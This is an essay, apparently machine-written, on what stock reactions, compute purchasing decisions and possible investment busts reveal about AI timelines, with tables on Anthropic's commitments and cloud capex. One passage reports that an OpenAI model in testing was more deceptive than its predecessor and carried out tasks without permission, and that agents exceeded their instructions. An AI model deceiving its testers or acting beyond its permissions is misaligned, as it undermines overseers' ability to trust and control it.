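DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 performed well although DeepSeek had used relatively little computing power, which suggested that advanced AI could arrive sooner than people thought and that more developers would be able to build it. Having more developers makes agreements on safety harder.

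After the release of DeepSeek R1, an advance in AI, Nvidia's shares fell 17.0% between 24 and 27 January 2025 and the Philadelphia chip index fell 9.1%, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value. Investors wondered how many high-end chips developers would still need, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). Cheaper AI could also have increased total demand for chips, but investors did not expect that at first.

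The losses came several days after the release, when third-party analyses and figures on the app's popularity had circulated. An event study with a one-day window around 20 January would have missed the reaction. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), a study of social media posts, dates the event to 27 January, when public attention peaked. That date suits a study of public attention, but using it to study share prices would be partly circular, because Nvidia's fall was one reason the public paid attention, and choosing a date on which prices crashed guarantees finding a crash.

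In July 2026 another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3. Nvidia's shares fell 4.6%, less than they had after DeepSeek released R1. According to the DeepSeek paper, Moonshot made no comparable claim about needing less computing power, and competing laboratories with few other strengths lost the most. Investors seem to have treated R1 as news about demand for chips and K3 as news about competition between laboratories. The paper doesn't adjust its figures for overall market movements, so they aren't estimates of the effect of either release.

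### Disappointing and faster progress

The doubts that followed GPT-5's release in August 2025 are the closest thing to news of a technical slowdown, but they built up over several weeks and have no clear event date. AI shares fell in the third week of August. By then investors had also read an MIT report that most corporate AI projects were earning nothing, and a warning from Altman that investors were overexcited. The MIT report was about whether companies could make money from existing AI, not when better AI will arrive. The episode therefore provides almost no evidence of how shares respond to a technical slowdown.

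News that AI is taking over paid work sooner than expected has clearer losers. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) studies the market's reaction to several announcements in early 2026, including signals from Anthropic about what its AI agents could do for businesses. Its clearest result is that, over the three days around 24 February, shares fell most at the service vendors whose revenue AI threatened most directly. There was also a wider sell-off in software shares that month.

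Trading volume roughly doubled for both these vendors and the comparison firms, and it rose by nearly half for financial firms that use such services. Investors were evidently reconsidering all three groups, but they mostly marked down the vendors, which had the most to lose. The paper describes its result as exploratory.

Shares in firms that AI might displace fell in February, when agents seemed to be advancing faster, and similar firms' shares rose in September, when a slower pace seemed possible. Neither episode is convincing alone, but opposite reactions to opposite news are better evidence than one sell-off. Still, the February news was about tasks that AI agents could already perform, so it may have changed investors' expectations for software revenue over the next two years without changing their views of transformative AI.

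Averaging over many events removes some of this noise. Borri and colleagues compared firms with high and low exposure to AI around releases from leading laboratories. The highly exposed firms outperformed by 1.7% over five days, or by 0.9% after adjusting for other known influences on returns, though the second figure is only weakly significant. Releases from other laboratories had smaller effects. Borri and colleagues also cite a study by Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, in which highly exposed firms outperformed others by about 5% after ChatGPT came out.

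Andrews and Farboodi find that Nvidia and the S&P 500 mostly did not react to model releases, but a release can still make one firm gain and another lose without moving the whole market. Björkegren finds hints that American technology firms' shares did worse around open-weight releases than around closed ones, which would fit the DeepSeek episode, but he considers these results too noisy to support much confidence.

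Exposed firms also outperformed in weeks without a leading release, by about 0.34% a week, compared with 0.60% in the whole sample. Share prices apparently reflect much of what investors learn about AI only gradually, so studies of single days will miss that part of the effect.

### When OpenAI did slow down

In late September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after several incidents in which its agents exceeded their instructions. On 28 September, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Two weeks earlier, Luria had said that this kind of action was missing.

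The Nasdaq fell 0.9% that day, more than on 14 September. But the ten-year bond yield also reached 5.24%, its highest in 19 years, after President Trump rejected an Iranian proposal to reopen the Strait of Hormuz and oil prices jumped. Heizereder (2026) cites the Associated Press for that explanation of the fall in a German market report, *OpenAI streicht KI-Modell nach gescheiterten Sicherheitstests*. The fall may also have come too early to be a reaction to the news about the model. If that news came out after trading closed, the first American prices to reflect it were those of 29 September, when Trump met the heads of AI companies.

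A weak reaction would be easy to explain because investors had already heard Altman call for caution, OpenAI could keep selling its existing models, and a pause at one company gives its rivals a chance to gain customers. One rival, Anthropic, released its Sonnet 5.5 model on the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. The delay might also be short, since OpenAI planned to train the model further and use it as a basis for later ones.

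OpenAI chose this delay in response to a technical failure. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that in testing, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without permission. These results could reasonably have led an investor to conclude that reliable agents were harder to build than expected, and a safety researcher to conclude that the next generation would be more dangerous.

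The next table compares the five episodes. The columns on timelines and risk give the most natural reading of the news, not a measured change in anyone's forecast.

| Episode | Arrival date | Risk | Who lost | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Earlier | Higher, because more developers could build advanced AI | Nvidia and other chip makers | No clear winner |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Somewhat later | Slightly lower | Unclear | Unclear |
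| AI agents, February 2026 | Earlier for paid use, unclear for transformative AI | Little direct news | Service and software firms | No clear winner |
| Calls for a slower pace, September 2026 | Later if companies act | Higher as things stand, lower if companies use the time well | Chip makers, SoftBank | Some software and cybersecurity firms |
| OpenAI's pause and shelved model, September 2026 | Later for OpenAI | Higher from the test results, lower from the caution | Unclear | Possibly OpenAI's rivals |

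Chip makers' shares fell when AI became cheaper to build and again when companies proposed to build it more slowly. Both pieces of news raised the prospect of weaker demand for chips, although the first brought the likely date of advanced AI forward and the second pushed it back.

### Why the September fall doesn't measure a later arrival date

On 14 September investors were reacting to several messages at once: AI companies might slow down, the people who knew the technology best thought it was more dangerous than they had previously admitted, and governments might regulate it, although Trump had rejected any need for more guardrails. Amodei had also argued that progress had become much faster since the summer, which is a reason to expect transformative AI earlier if nobody slows down.

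The invented AI developer from the section on valuations expects transformative AI in five years and is worth 431. A delay of about three and a half months would lower its value by 5.9%, as much as the chip index fell. So would a rise of about four percentage points in the risk of extinction when transformative AI arrives, or a regulation that cuts the value of the finished business by about 4%. The share price would fall by the same amount in each case, but a forecaster estimating catastrophic risk would respond very differently to the three causes.

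A higher risk of extinction can't be the main reason for that day's price changes, because it would lower the value of nearly all long-lived assets, and most large American shares rose. The gains in cybersecurity shares suggest that investors took smaller dangers seriously. The gains in software shares fit slower AI progress, whether the slowdown is deliberate or technical. Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the American housing market before 2008, thought the safety warnings were cover for "real uncontrollable slowing growth". If other investors agreed with him, they sold chip shares because they took the calls for safety as a sign that AI would disappoint.

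The effect of regulation is even harder to identify, because regulation could help the companies it restricts. Luria suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI were encouraging rules they could shape to keep out competitors. Neither company was listed, so share prices that day could not show whether investors agreed.

An event that gave investors only one of these pieces of information would be a better test. If an earthquake closed a chip factory for a year, it would delay AI without revealing anything about how dangerous AI is or how governments intend to treat it. Software firms' shares would be the better measure, because the closure would directly reduce chip makers' sales regardless of its effect on when AI arrives.

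## How much computing power to buy when the date is uncertain

An AI company can't respond to a change in expected AI timelines as quickly as an investor can sell shares, because it has to order computing power a year or two before it can use it, and often has to pay whether or not customers come. In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic wasn't buying far more computing power. Amodei expected "a country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel laureate, within a few years, but he replied that a forecast wrong by a single year could bankrupt the company.

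### A trillion-dollar order

Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about tenfold a year, from $100 million at the end of 2023 to $1 billion at the end of 2024 and $9–10 billion at the end of 2025. If the company had assumed two more years of this growth and ordered computing power to match, it would have committed to spending $1 trillion a year from the end of 2027, or $5 trillion over five years. The table starts from revenue of $10 billion at the end of 2025.

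| What happens to revenue | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | Shortfall against a $1 trillion yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows tenfold a year | $100 billion | $1,000 billion | None |
| Grows slightly more slowly | $89 billion | $800 billion | $200 billion |
| Grows fivefold a year | $50 billion | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Stalls for a year, then grows tenfold | $10 billion | $100 billion | $900 billion |

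Amodei said that even with revenue of $800 billion there would be "no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". That seems plausible even for a company whose revenue would have grown 80-fold in two years, because the $200 billion shortfall exceeds the $141 billion that, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised in total by October 2026. The shortfall also covers only one year and leaves out salaries and every other cost.

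Amodei was more confident about when the technology would arrive than about when it would bring in revenue. He was 90% confident that his "country of geniuses" would arrive within ten years, and his hunch was one to two years. According to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026), he thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow a year or two after that, or conceivably five. The order for computing power could therefore ruin Anthropic even if the AI arrived on time.

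Patel objected that somebody who expected such AI within one to three years should want $10 trillion of computing power by 2029 at the latest, and that Anthropic didn't seem to be building up to that. In reply, Amodei estimated that the industry as a whole was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and would roughly triple that each year, to perhaps 300 gigawatts in 2029. At his figure of $10–15 billion a year for each gigawatt, that would cost at least $3 trillion a year. This only partly answers Patel, because the other companies face the same problem, and if all of them were as careful as Anthropic, the total would grow more slowly. Patel later added that somebody who thought trillions of dollars of value were ten years away could hold the same position as Amodei. Amodei disagreed, saying he found it hard to see how revenue could fail to reach trillions of dollars before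 2030.

### Anthropic's revenue in 2026

Anthropic's growth in 2026 exceeded even the tenfold path. Its run rate (recent sales converted to a yearly figure) was about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and had passed $30 billion by April, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), citing the company's latest filing, puts it at about $81 billion on 31 October. Tenfold yearly growth would have brought it to only about $61 billion by then. No outsider has verified the $81 billion, which comes from internal data. Recorded revenue for the third quarter was $17 billion, equivalent to $68 billion a year.

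Investors cut their year-end forecasts for Anthropic to about $74 billion after its growth slowed in the third quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. If those were forecasts of the run rate, Anthropic had passed them by the end of October. The same filing also includes a warning that growth may slow sharply, as Ehsan (2026) points out in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*. Investors misjudged revenue only two or three months ahead, and Anthropic has to order computing power much further ahead than that.

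Even after such a year, the trillion-dollar order would look reckless, because revenue would have to grow another twelvefold in the 14 months to the end of 2027 to cover it. Fivefold yearly growth from October's level would bring revenue to about $530 billion, just over half the bill. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) reports that before October's jump, Anthropic forecast revenue of $190–200 billion for all of 2028.

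Caution also left Anthropic short of computing power. The company says in its prospectus that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with customers wanting more than it could supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Amodei had accepted the risk of a shortage in February, when he said that Anthropic's purchases would not cover another full tenfold increase.

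### Why an order is hard to undo

Economists call an investment irreversible if the buyer can't get most of the money back by cancelling or reselling. Buying computing power is close to irreversible. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and some of its contracts require payment even if it uses less than it ordered. A company that owns its chips could sell them, but it would most want to sell when demand for AI was lower than expected, and other companies would then be selling too.

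Chips also lose value while their owner waits. At Wachter and Wachter's loss rate of 25% a year, less than a quarter of the original value would remain after the five-year lag that Amodei thought just possible. That rate corresponds to a working life of four years, but the big technology companies assume longer ones in their accounts. Amazon had extended the assumed life of its servers to six years, but in 2025 cut it back to five for some equipment because AI technology was changing so fast. It also took a $920 million charge for equipment it had retired early.

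Wachter and Wachter consider railways the closest historical parallel to the AI build-out, but a railway line built ten years too soon could still carry trains when the traffic came, while a chip bought that early would be scrap by the time it was needed. American track mileage kept growing until 1916, and railways abandoned much of it only decades after the boom.

A company can limit the damage by buying the durable parts of an AI campus first. Wachter and Wachter cite estimates by the finance scholar Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that buildings and power supply make up about a third of the cost of a campus, and computing equipment about two thirds. Buildings and grid connections last for decades, so a company could secure them early and wait for better news about demand before ordering the chips. This works only if chip makers can deliver quickly once the company orders.

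A company can also switch unsold capacity to research. In a simplified example that Amodei gave Patel, a company spends $100 billion a year on computing power. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half for research, so its profit is $50 billion. If customers want only half as much, revenue falls to $75 billion and the company loses $25 billion, but it has $75 billion of computing power for research instead of $50 billion. If they want 50% more than in the first case, it makes a profit of $125 billion but has only $25 billion of computing power left for research. In this example, a large profit means that the company bought too little computing power. Weak sales can even speed up research, as long as someone covers the loss.

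### Two orders and two dates

Suppose a company must spend either 100 or 300 on computing power, which can support sales worth twice what it spends. Over the life of the contract, customers will want to buy 600 if demand comes early but only 150 if it comes late.

| | Early demand | Late demand |
|---|---|---|
| Small order (100) | Profit of 100 | Profit of 50 |
| Large order (300) | Profit of 300 | Loss of 150 |

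Ordering too little costs the company 200 in missed profit if demand comes early. Ordering too much also costs 200, the difference between a profit of 50 and a loss of 150. A company that can absorb the loss should therefore place the large order if it thinks early demand is more than 50% likely.

If the company instead has only 100 in cash, cannot borrow, and has an existing business worth 450, late demand after a large order would bankrupt it. Its owners would lose 550 instead of 150, so they should choose the large order only if the chance of early demand is above 75%. But a shortage of cash doesn't always make a company careful. If the existing business were worth nothing, the owners could lose only their 100 and creditors would bear the rest, so the large order would be attractive if the chance of early demand were above 43%.

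Companies can also start small and order more once they see the demand. Suppose the extra capacity, because it comes late, earns only half of the 200 that a company misses by ordering small. At even odds, the expected profit is 75 for either the large or the small order alone and 125 for starting small and adding later, so being able to wait is worth 50.

| | Must order everything now | Can add capacity later |
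|---|---|---|
| Company that can absorb the loss | 50% | 67% |
| Company that would go bankrupt and lose its business | 75% | 86% |

*Chance of early demand above which the large order is best*

Longer lead times reduce the value of waiting. If capacity added later earned only a quarter of the missed profit, the 67% would fall to 57%. A shortage of chips or grid connections can therefore lead companies to order more immediately, even if their timelines haven't changed.

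All these probabilities are for demand from paying customers, not for the arrival of transformative AI. Someone might see an 80% chance that very capable AI arrives in time and a 60% chance that, if it does, customers adopt it quickly enough. The chance of early demand is then 48%, which makes the small order better even for a company with plenty of cash. So Amodei's purchases are compatible with his short timelines, contrary to what Patel suspected.

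### Anthropic, OpenAI and the cloud companies

Anthropic has roughly followed the pattern of starting small and adding more later. In November 2025 it announced that it would spend $50 billion on American infrastructure. As its revenue rose, it signed much larger contracts, including one with Amazon for at least $110 billion through 2036 and others with SpaceXAI for up to $120.5 billion, according to Hindustan Times.

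Anthropic's commitments now total $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing. Earlier figures were lower. In September, Reuters reported $518 billion from a confidential draft of the prospectus, about 80% of it payable regardless of use or impossible to cancel. In October, MarketWatch estimated up to $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains that these two figures cover different things. Another $150–175 billion of arrangements have no fixed dollar amount, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

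The timing of Anthropic's payments for computing matters more than the total. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months to September 2027 and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, with nearly all of the rest due between 2031 and 2045. If revenue stayed at $81 billion a year, partner fees and marketing would take about 19% of it, judging by Tom's Hardware's estimates for the first half of 2026. That would leave $66 billion a year for computing. Anthropic would be about $5 billion short in the first year, and then about $52 billion short a year on average until the end of 2030. Its $131 billion in cash would cover the shortfall until early 2030. Paying salaries would use up the cash sooner, and selling shares would make it last longer.

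So Anthropic could survive if the growth it expects came two or more years late, whereas the trillion-dollar order would have left it no room for error. But its margin for error is shrinking. Revenue for each dollar of computing rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to $1.70 in the third. If the two sources measure it in the same way, spending on computing rose by more than 70% that quarter, while revenue rose by 45%. Anthropic had warned that new hardware would arrive before the revenue to pay for it.

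Outsiders know less about OpenAI, which has filed for a listing only confidentially. Even its revenue is uncertain. PYMNTS put its run rate near $50 billion in October, but Axios, citing unnamed sources, had reported almost $70 billion in late September. Amazon has disclosed that OpenAI will use about 2 gigawatts of its capacity, starting in 2027, compared with up to 5 gigawatts for Anthropic. Amodei told Patel that business customers are less fickle than consumers and bring better margins, so a company like his has more room for mistakes. He also said that some competitors, whom he didn't name, seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet", though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

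The large cloud companies are in a stronger position because most of them earn large profits elsewhere. Wachter and Wachter took the spending figures for these firms from their filings and made their own estimates for 2027.

| Company | 2025 | 2026, forecast | 2027, estimate | Main support for the 2027 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $132 billion | $200 billion | $285 billion | Contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic |
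| Alphabet | $91 billion | $180 billion | $255 billion | Contracts to supply its AI chips to customers |
| Microsoft | $65 billion | $175 billion | $250 billion | $196.6 billion of leases that have yet to begin |
| Meta | $72 billion | $135 billion | $195 billion | Stated plans to keep increasing investment |
| Oracle | $21 billion | $65 billion | $105 billion | Higher revenue guidance and $50 billion of new financing |
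| Total | $381 billion | $755 billion | $1,090 billion | |

The forecasts for 2026 are somewhat out of date. In July, Amazon raised its spending plan to about $220 billion and Alphabet raised its plan to $195–205 billion, according to Fortune and SiliconANGLE.

Contracts protect the cloud companies only if their customers can pay. Amazon is building partly for Anthropic and OpenAI, so if demand for AI came late, their financial trouble would soon hurt Amazon. Some suppliers also own shares in Anthropic or will after its listing, so they could lose on both the contracts and the shares. Oracle has shifted more of the risk to its customers, who in many of its large AI contracts pay for the chips in advance or supply them. Alphabet has taken on extra risk by promising more than $70 billion of support for data centres and power supply that other companies are building.

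### What the sector's spending implies

The five companies will spend about $2.45 trillion between 2024 and 2027 if Wachter and Wachter's figures hold. By 2026 their yearly spending would equal 2.4% of American GDP, compared with about 1.5% at the peak of the late-1990s telecommunications boom. Wachter and Wachter make the same break-even calculation for the five companies together as for each one.

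They assume that the $155 billion the companies spent in 2022 only replaced equipment that had worn out. At a 25% yearly loss of value, the companies then owned $620 billion of AI capital. If AI productivity multiplies by *m*, the amount of capital worth owning also multiplies by *m*. Over four years, the companies must replace a quarter of the old stock, expand to the new one, and then replace a quarter of the new stock in each of the three remaining years:

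2,452 / 620 = 0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25m

This gives an *m* of about 2.7. A smaller jump would mean the companies are wasting money. The result depends on the estimate for 2027, which makes up 44% of the total. If spending in 2027 only matched the 2026 forecast, the same formula would give 2.4. Assuming equipment lasts longer, Wachter and Wachter get 2.2. If the companies expand mostly near the end of the period, as the spending figures suggest, *m* rises to between 3.4 and 5.0.

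In their May 2026 slides, Wachter and Wachter call the 2.7 jump a lower bound in one place and an upper bound in another. Both descriptions make sense, because the companies need at least this jump to earn their required return, but the true jump may be smaller if managers are too optimistic or if each company is building for a market that only some of them can win. The calculation shows what managers must believe to justify their spending, but it isn't evidence that they are right.

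The jump alone is also far from transformative AI. In the model, it raises AI's share of output from 3% to 8% and adds about 5% to GDP by 2030. That is still much more than the 0.7 percentage points of extra productivity over ten years that the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated from the tasks AI can do.

Wachter and Wachter model larger effects by adding further jumps of the same size. In their model, there is a 50% chance in 2028, and again in 2029, that another jump will follow the next year.

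| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | AI's share of output | Extra GDP by 2030 | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25% | 8% | 5% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | One | 50% | 19% | 20% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | Two | 25% | 39% | 58% | $3,192 billion |

The paper's introduction gives growth of about 40 percentage points in the top scenario, but its abstract and detailed results give 58. The higher figure fits the rest of the model, because total output must grow by 58% if AI's share of it rises from 3.1% to 38.7% while everything else stays the same size.

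The probabilities in the table come entirely from the assumed 50%. Wachter and Wachter chose it because it expresses the greatest uncertainty about a yes-or-no event, so a forecaster can learn nothing about AI from the 25% chance of a "singularity" by 2030. The next table separates the evidence from the assumptions.

| Figure | Where it comes from | How much weight it can bear |
|---|---|---|
| $381 billion in 2025 | Company accounts | A lot, though it includes some spending unrelated to AI |
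| $755 billion in 2026 | Company forecasts, and analysts' for Microsoft | A fair amount, though now probably too low |
| $1,090 billion in 2027 | Wachter and Wachter's estimates, since no company had given a forecast | Less, because companies can still change their plans |
| 2.7-fold jump | Calculated from the spending | Only as much as the managers' judgement |
| 50% chance a year in 2028 and 2029 | Assumed | None as a forecast |
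| 4% chance a year after 2030 | Inferred from share prices across the whole market | Little, because it changes a lot with the return that investors require |

Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, gives a similar interpretation of the paper. It treats the moderate scenario as the most useful for decisions and the other two as extreme cases that depend on further speculative jumps.

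The paper's gigawatt figures warrant more caution than its dollar figures. Wachter and Wachter convert the value of AI capital to gigawatts at $12.5 billion each, citing Amodei, but his figure of $10–15 billion was a cost per year. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that building a gigawatt costs as much as $40 billion. At that price, the capital in the moderate scenario would amount to about 44 gigawatts instead of 141.

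Amodei's forecast goes well beyond what the companies' spending implies, so they are not spending as if they were sure he is right. Wachter and Wachter treat his "country of geniuses" as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, which adds about $52 trillion to yearly output. That would take roughly three further jumps, one more than in the singularity scenario.

Their caution doesn't prove that they reject his view. Wachter and Wachter's model leaves out the cost of going bankrupt. In the invented example above, a company that gave early demand a 70% chance could still sensibly place the small order. Managers may therefore expect advanced AI sooner than their spending suggests, although competition can also lead them to spend as if they were more confident than they are.

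Even if the first jump in productivity is real, it doesn't justify spending at the 2027 rate forever. In the moderate scenario, once the companies have the capital they want, they need only $441 billion a year to maintain it, about 60% less than the estimate for 2027. Keeping yearly spending above $1 trillion would require another jump of the same size.

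## What an investment bust would do to timelines and to risk

The large cloud companies can keep spending $1 trillion a year only if AI revenue keeps rising steeply, and they now borrow a growing share of the money. If the revenue comes several years late, lenders may stop lending before transformative AI arrives. Such a bust would be a technical slowdown, because developers would still want to move fast but could no longer afford to.

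### How late returns could end the boom

*After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) cites two estimates of how much revenue the AI industry needs. J.P. Morgan expects $5 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure over five years, which would take $650 billion a year in revenue to justify. The consultancy Bain puts the necessary revenue at $2 trillion a year. The paper, written in March 2026, compares these figures with 2025 revenue of $13 billion at OpenAI and $4 billion at Anthropic. By the autumn, the two companies' combined annual run rate was between $130 billion and $150 billion, a little over a fifth of the lower estimate. The gap is closing fast, but companies that have borrowed need it to close before their loans fall due.

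In its 2026 annual report, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, compares the AI boom to the canal, railway and dot-com booms, all of which ended in recessions, but stops short of calling it a bubble (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*). Capital expenditure at the five largest cloud companies is outpacing their earnings and free cash flow. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) names corporate bonds as these companies' main source of outside money. When a company depends on debt instead of its own profits to build, its lenders decide how long it can wait for late revenue.

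Lenders could also withdraw for reasons unrelated to AI. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in early 2026 raised oil prices and inflation, and Lichtenberg notes that the higher interest rates needed to contain inflation could end a debt-funded boom. Such a bust would delay AI without showing that the methods work less well than expected. If funding fell because customers found AI disappointing, forecasters should expect a delay and also put less weight on the theories behind short timelines.

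Successful automation might itself make further investment unprofitable. *Progress and peril* (2026), a chapter of the BIS's annual report, includes a scenario in which workers who lose income to AI buy less, so firms see a shrinking market for what AI produces and stop investing in automating the next task. Economic growth rises at first, then falls below its historical trend of 2% a year. This is one of four simulated scenarios, not a forecast.

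### Why companies might build too much

*The AI investment race*, a BIS working paper from July 2026, models how competition leads firms to over-invest. Firms compete for a few dominant positions, and a firm that spends more improves its own chances partly by reducing its rivals' chances. It ignores their loss when it decides how much to spend, so total investment exceeds what the technology's benefits to society would justify.

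A textbook contest, much simpler than the BIS model, shows the effect. Suppose the winner gets a prize worth $1,000 billion, each company's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, and each company spends the amount that maximises its own expected profit. The results, in billions of dollars, are as follows.

| Number of companies | Each spends | Total spending | Surplus for the group | Surplus if the prize turns out to be worth 700 |
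|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 500 | 500 | 200 |
| 5 | 160 | 800 | 200 | −100 |
| 10 | 90 | 900 | 100 | −200 |

Five competing companies together spend 80% of the expected prize, so they lose money as a group if the prize turns out 30% smaller than expected. BIS economists found the same pattern in their modelling for the annual report, where the sector's surplus shrinks and could become negative as competition pushes up capital expenditure.

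The working paper calibrates its model to company accounts and disclosed deals. In the conservative baseline, companies invest about 50% more than the socially efficient amount. When demand is less elastic, meaning that customers buy little more when prices fall, companies invest around three times the efficient amount, presumably because extra capacity then mostly takes sales from rivals. If the baseline result applied to the $755 billion that the five cloud companies are forecast to spend in 2026, about $250 billion of it would be excess. At three times the efficient amount, the excess would be about $500 billion.

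The large difference between these results shows how much depends on demand, and nobody knows how demand for much better AI will respond to its price. The data on deals are also incomplete because, as BIS complains, companies disclose the terms poorly. The paper finds that only a strong increase in productivity from AI can sustain the boom. Somebody with Kokotajlo's timeline expects such an increase, so the model describes what happens to investors if the increase does not come, but it does not refute short timelines.

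### How a disappointment leads to forced sales

Suppose a company owns chips worth $100 billion and owes $60 billion. Weak revenue cuts the chips' value to $70 billion. If lenders cap the debt at 60% of the chips' value, the company must sell $45 billion of chips to repay debt, nearly two thirds of its holdings. If it owed $30 billion and the cap were 30%, it would have to sell only about $13 billion.

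When an AI company has to sell assets in a bust, the most likely buyers are other AI companies. They may be selling too, so prices fall further and force more sales. In *The AI investment race*, the losses from these sales are larger when companies have more debt, and a larger boom leads to a deeper bust. Companies also make a bust more likely when they rush to invest early to get a head start.

Circular financing, in which a chip maker or cloud company buys a stake in an AI developer that then buys chips or computing power from it, spreads the damage. The Institute for New Economic Thinking gives several linked examples: Nvidia invests in OpenAI, which wants to buy millions of its chips; OpenAI buys computing power from Oracle, another Nvidia customer; and Nvidia owns about 5% of CoreWeave, which also buys its chips. Quartz reports that Oracle has turned to bond markets and private lenders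 to build data centres for OpenAI, which has committed to buying up to $300 billion of computing power over five years.

If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle would lose the revenue but still owe its lenders. Nvidia would lose orders from both companies, and its stake in OpenAI would fall in value. In the working paper's network analysis, one firm's failure can spread through such links, especially when a few firms dominate the network.

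Some of the weakest firms are the contractors that build data centres and lease them to cloud companies. They have little money to fall back on, and their long leases contain exit clauses. Some owners may have pledged the same asset to several lenders. Funds that lend directly to companies have about 15% of their portfolios in AI and information technology, and investors in a few of these funds have already asked for their money back. Zhang Tao, who represents the BIS in Asia and the Pacific, thinks a correction could unfold much faster than past banking crises because so much of the money comes from lightly regulated lenders.

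### What could remain after prices fall

Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, argues that overpriced shares can finance a lasting increase in AI capital. In his model, the economy can settle with either a little AI capital or a lot. With a lot, AI does more of the work and capital owners receive more of the income. They save much of it, which keeps interest rates low enough for the large stock of capital to be worth maintaining. But investors who value firms correctly would never finance the move to the high-capital economy, so it happens only if investors overestimate the returns on capital for a time.

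Their optimism fades as the returns fail to appear. The extra return they expect after t years is

x = x₀ / (1 + ht)

where x₀ is the extra return they expected at the start and h measures how fast they learn. If they begin by expecting an extra 4% a year and h is 0.5, they expect an extra 2% after two years and 1% after six. Meanwhile, the growing stock of capital reduces the amount of optimism needed to keep the expansion going. If the stock reaches a critical size before the optimism gives out, share prices decline gradually and the capital stays. If it doesn't, share prices crash and the economy returns to where it started. Moderate optimism that lasts can therefore achieve more than strong optimism that investors quickly abandon.

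Share prices fall in both cases, so a fall alone does not show that AI has failed. In the model, a sudden crash is a worse sign than a gradual decline. Caballero calls his figures illustrative, so they can't show how much capital is enough or whether the build-out has reached that amount.

His example also assumes that capital wears out at 5% a year, compared with Wachter and Wachter's 25%, so his argument suits buildings and grid connections better than chips. The model leaves out debt, which could force owners to sell even when the capital is worth keeping. But a forced sale only changes who owns the chips, so AI progress would suffer mainly because companies stopped buying new ones.

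### From less money to slower progress

Even a large cut in capital expenditure would not immediately reduce the computing power in use. On Wachter and Wachter's figures, the five cloud companies will own about $2.2 trillion of AI capital at the end of 2027, and replacing what it loses in value will cost about $540 billion a year. If the companies halved their estimated spending of $1,090 billion, their stock of AI capital would stop growing but would not shrink. Computing power would still increase, because new chips do more for the same money.

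Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how slower growth in computing power would affect METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete with a given reliability. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is the computing power used for training, and A is the factor by which better algorithms multiply its effect. E is the computing power used for experiments, which developers run to find better algorithms. If β is positive, improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better, and λ measures how much it helps to run more experiments.

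Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon and computing power both grew at roughly constant rates. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of the total, the equations imply that

growth rate of the time horizon = c × growth rate of research computing power

so halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of the time horizon. On their estimates, doubling the computing power used for training raises the horizon by about 37% if algorithms stay the same. Doubling the computing power for experiments as well eventually raises it by about 85% in total, because the experiments produce better algorithms.

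To test the first part, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models in each family share the same algorithms. Over about four orders of magnitude of computing power, the relationship was close to the one the theory requires, but it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The researchers do not consider the evidence decisive.

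They then applied the formula to OpenAI's spending forecasts, as reported in September 2025. In those forecasts, computing power grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% reliability | 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
| One-month tasks, 80% reliability | 7 years |

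Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress they require has to happen after the slowdown begins. If the levelling-off among the largest models is real, the delay for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven.

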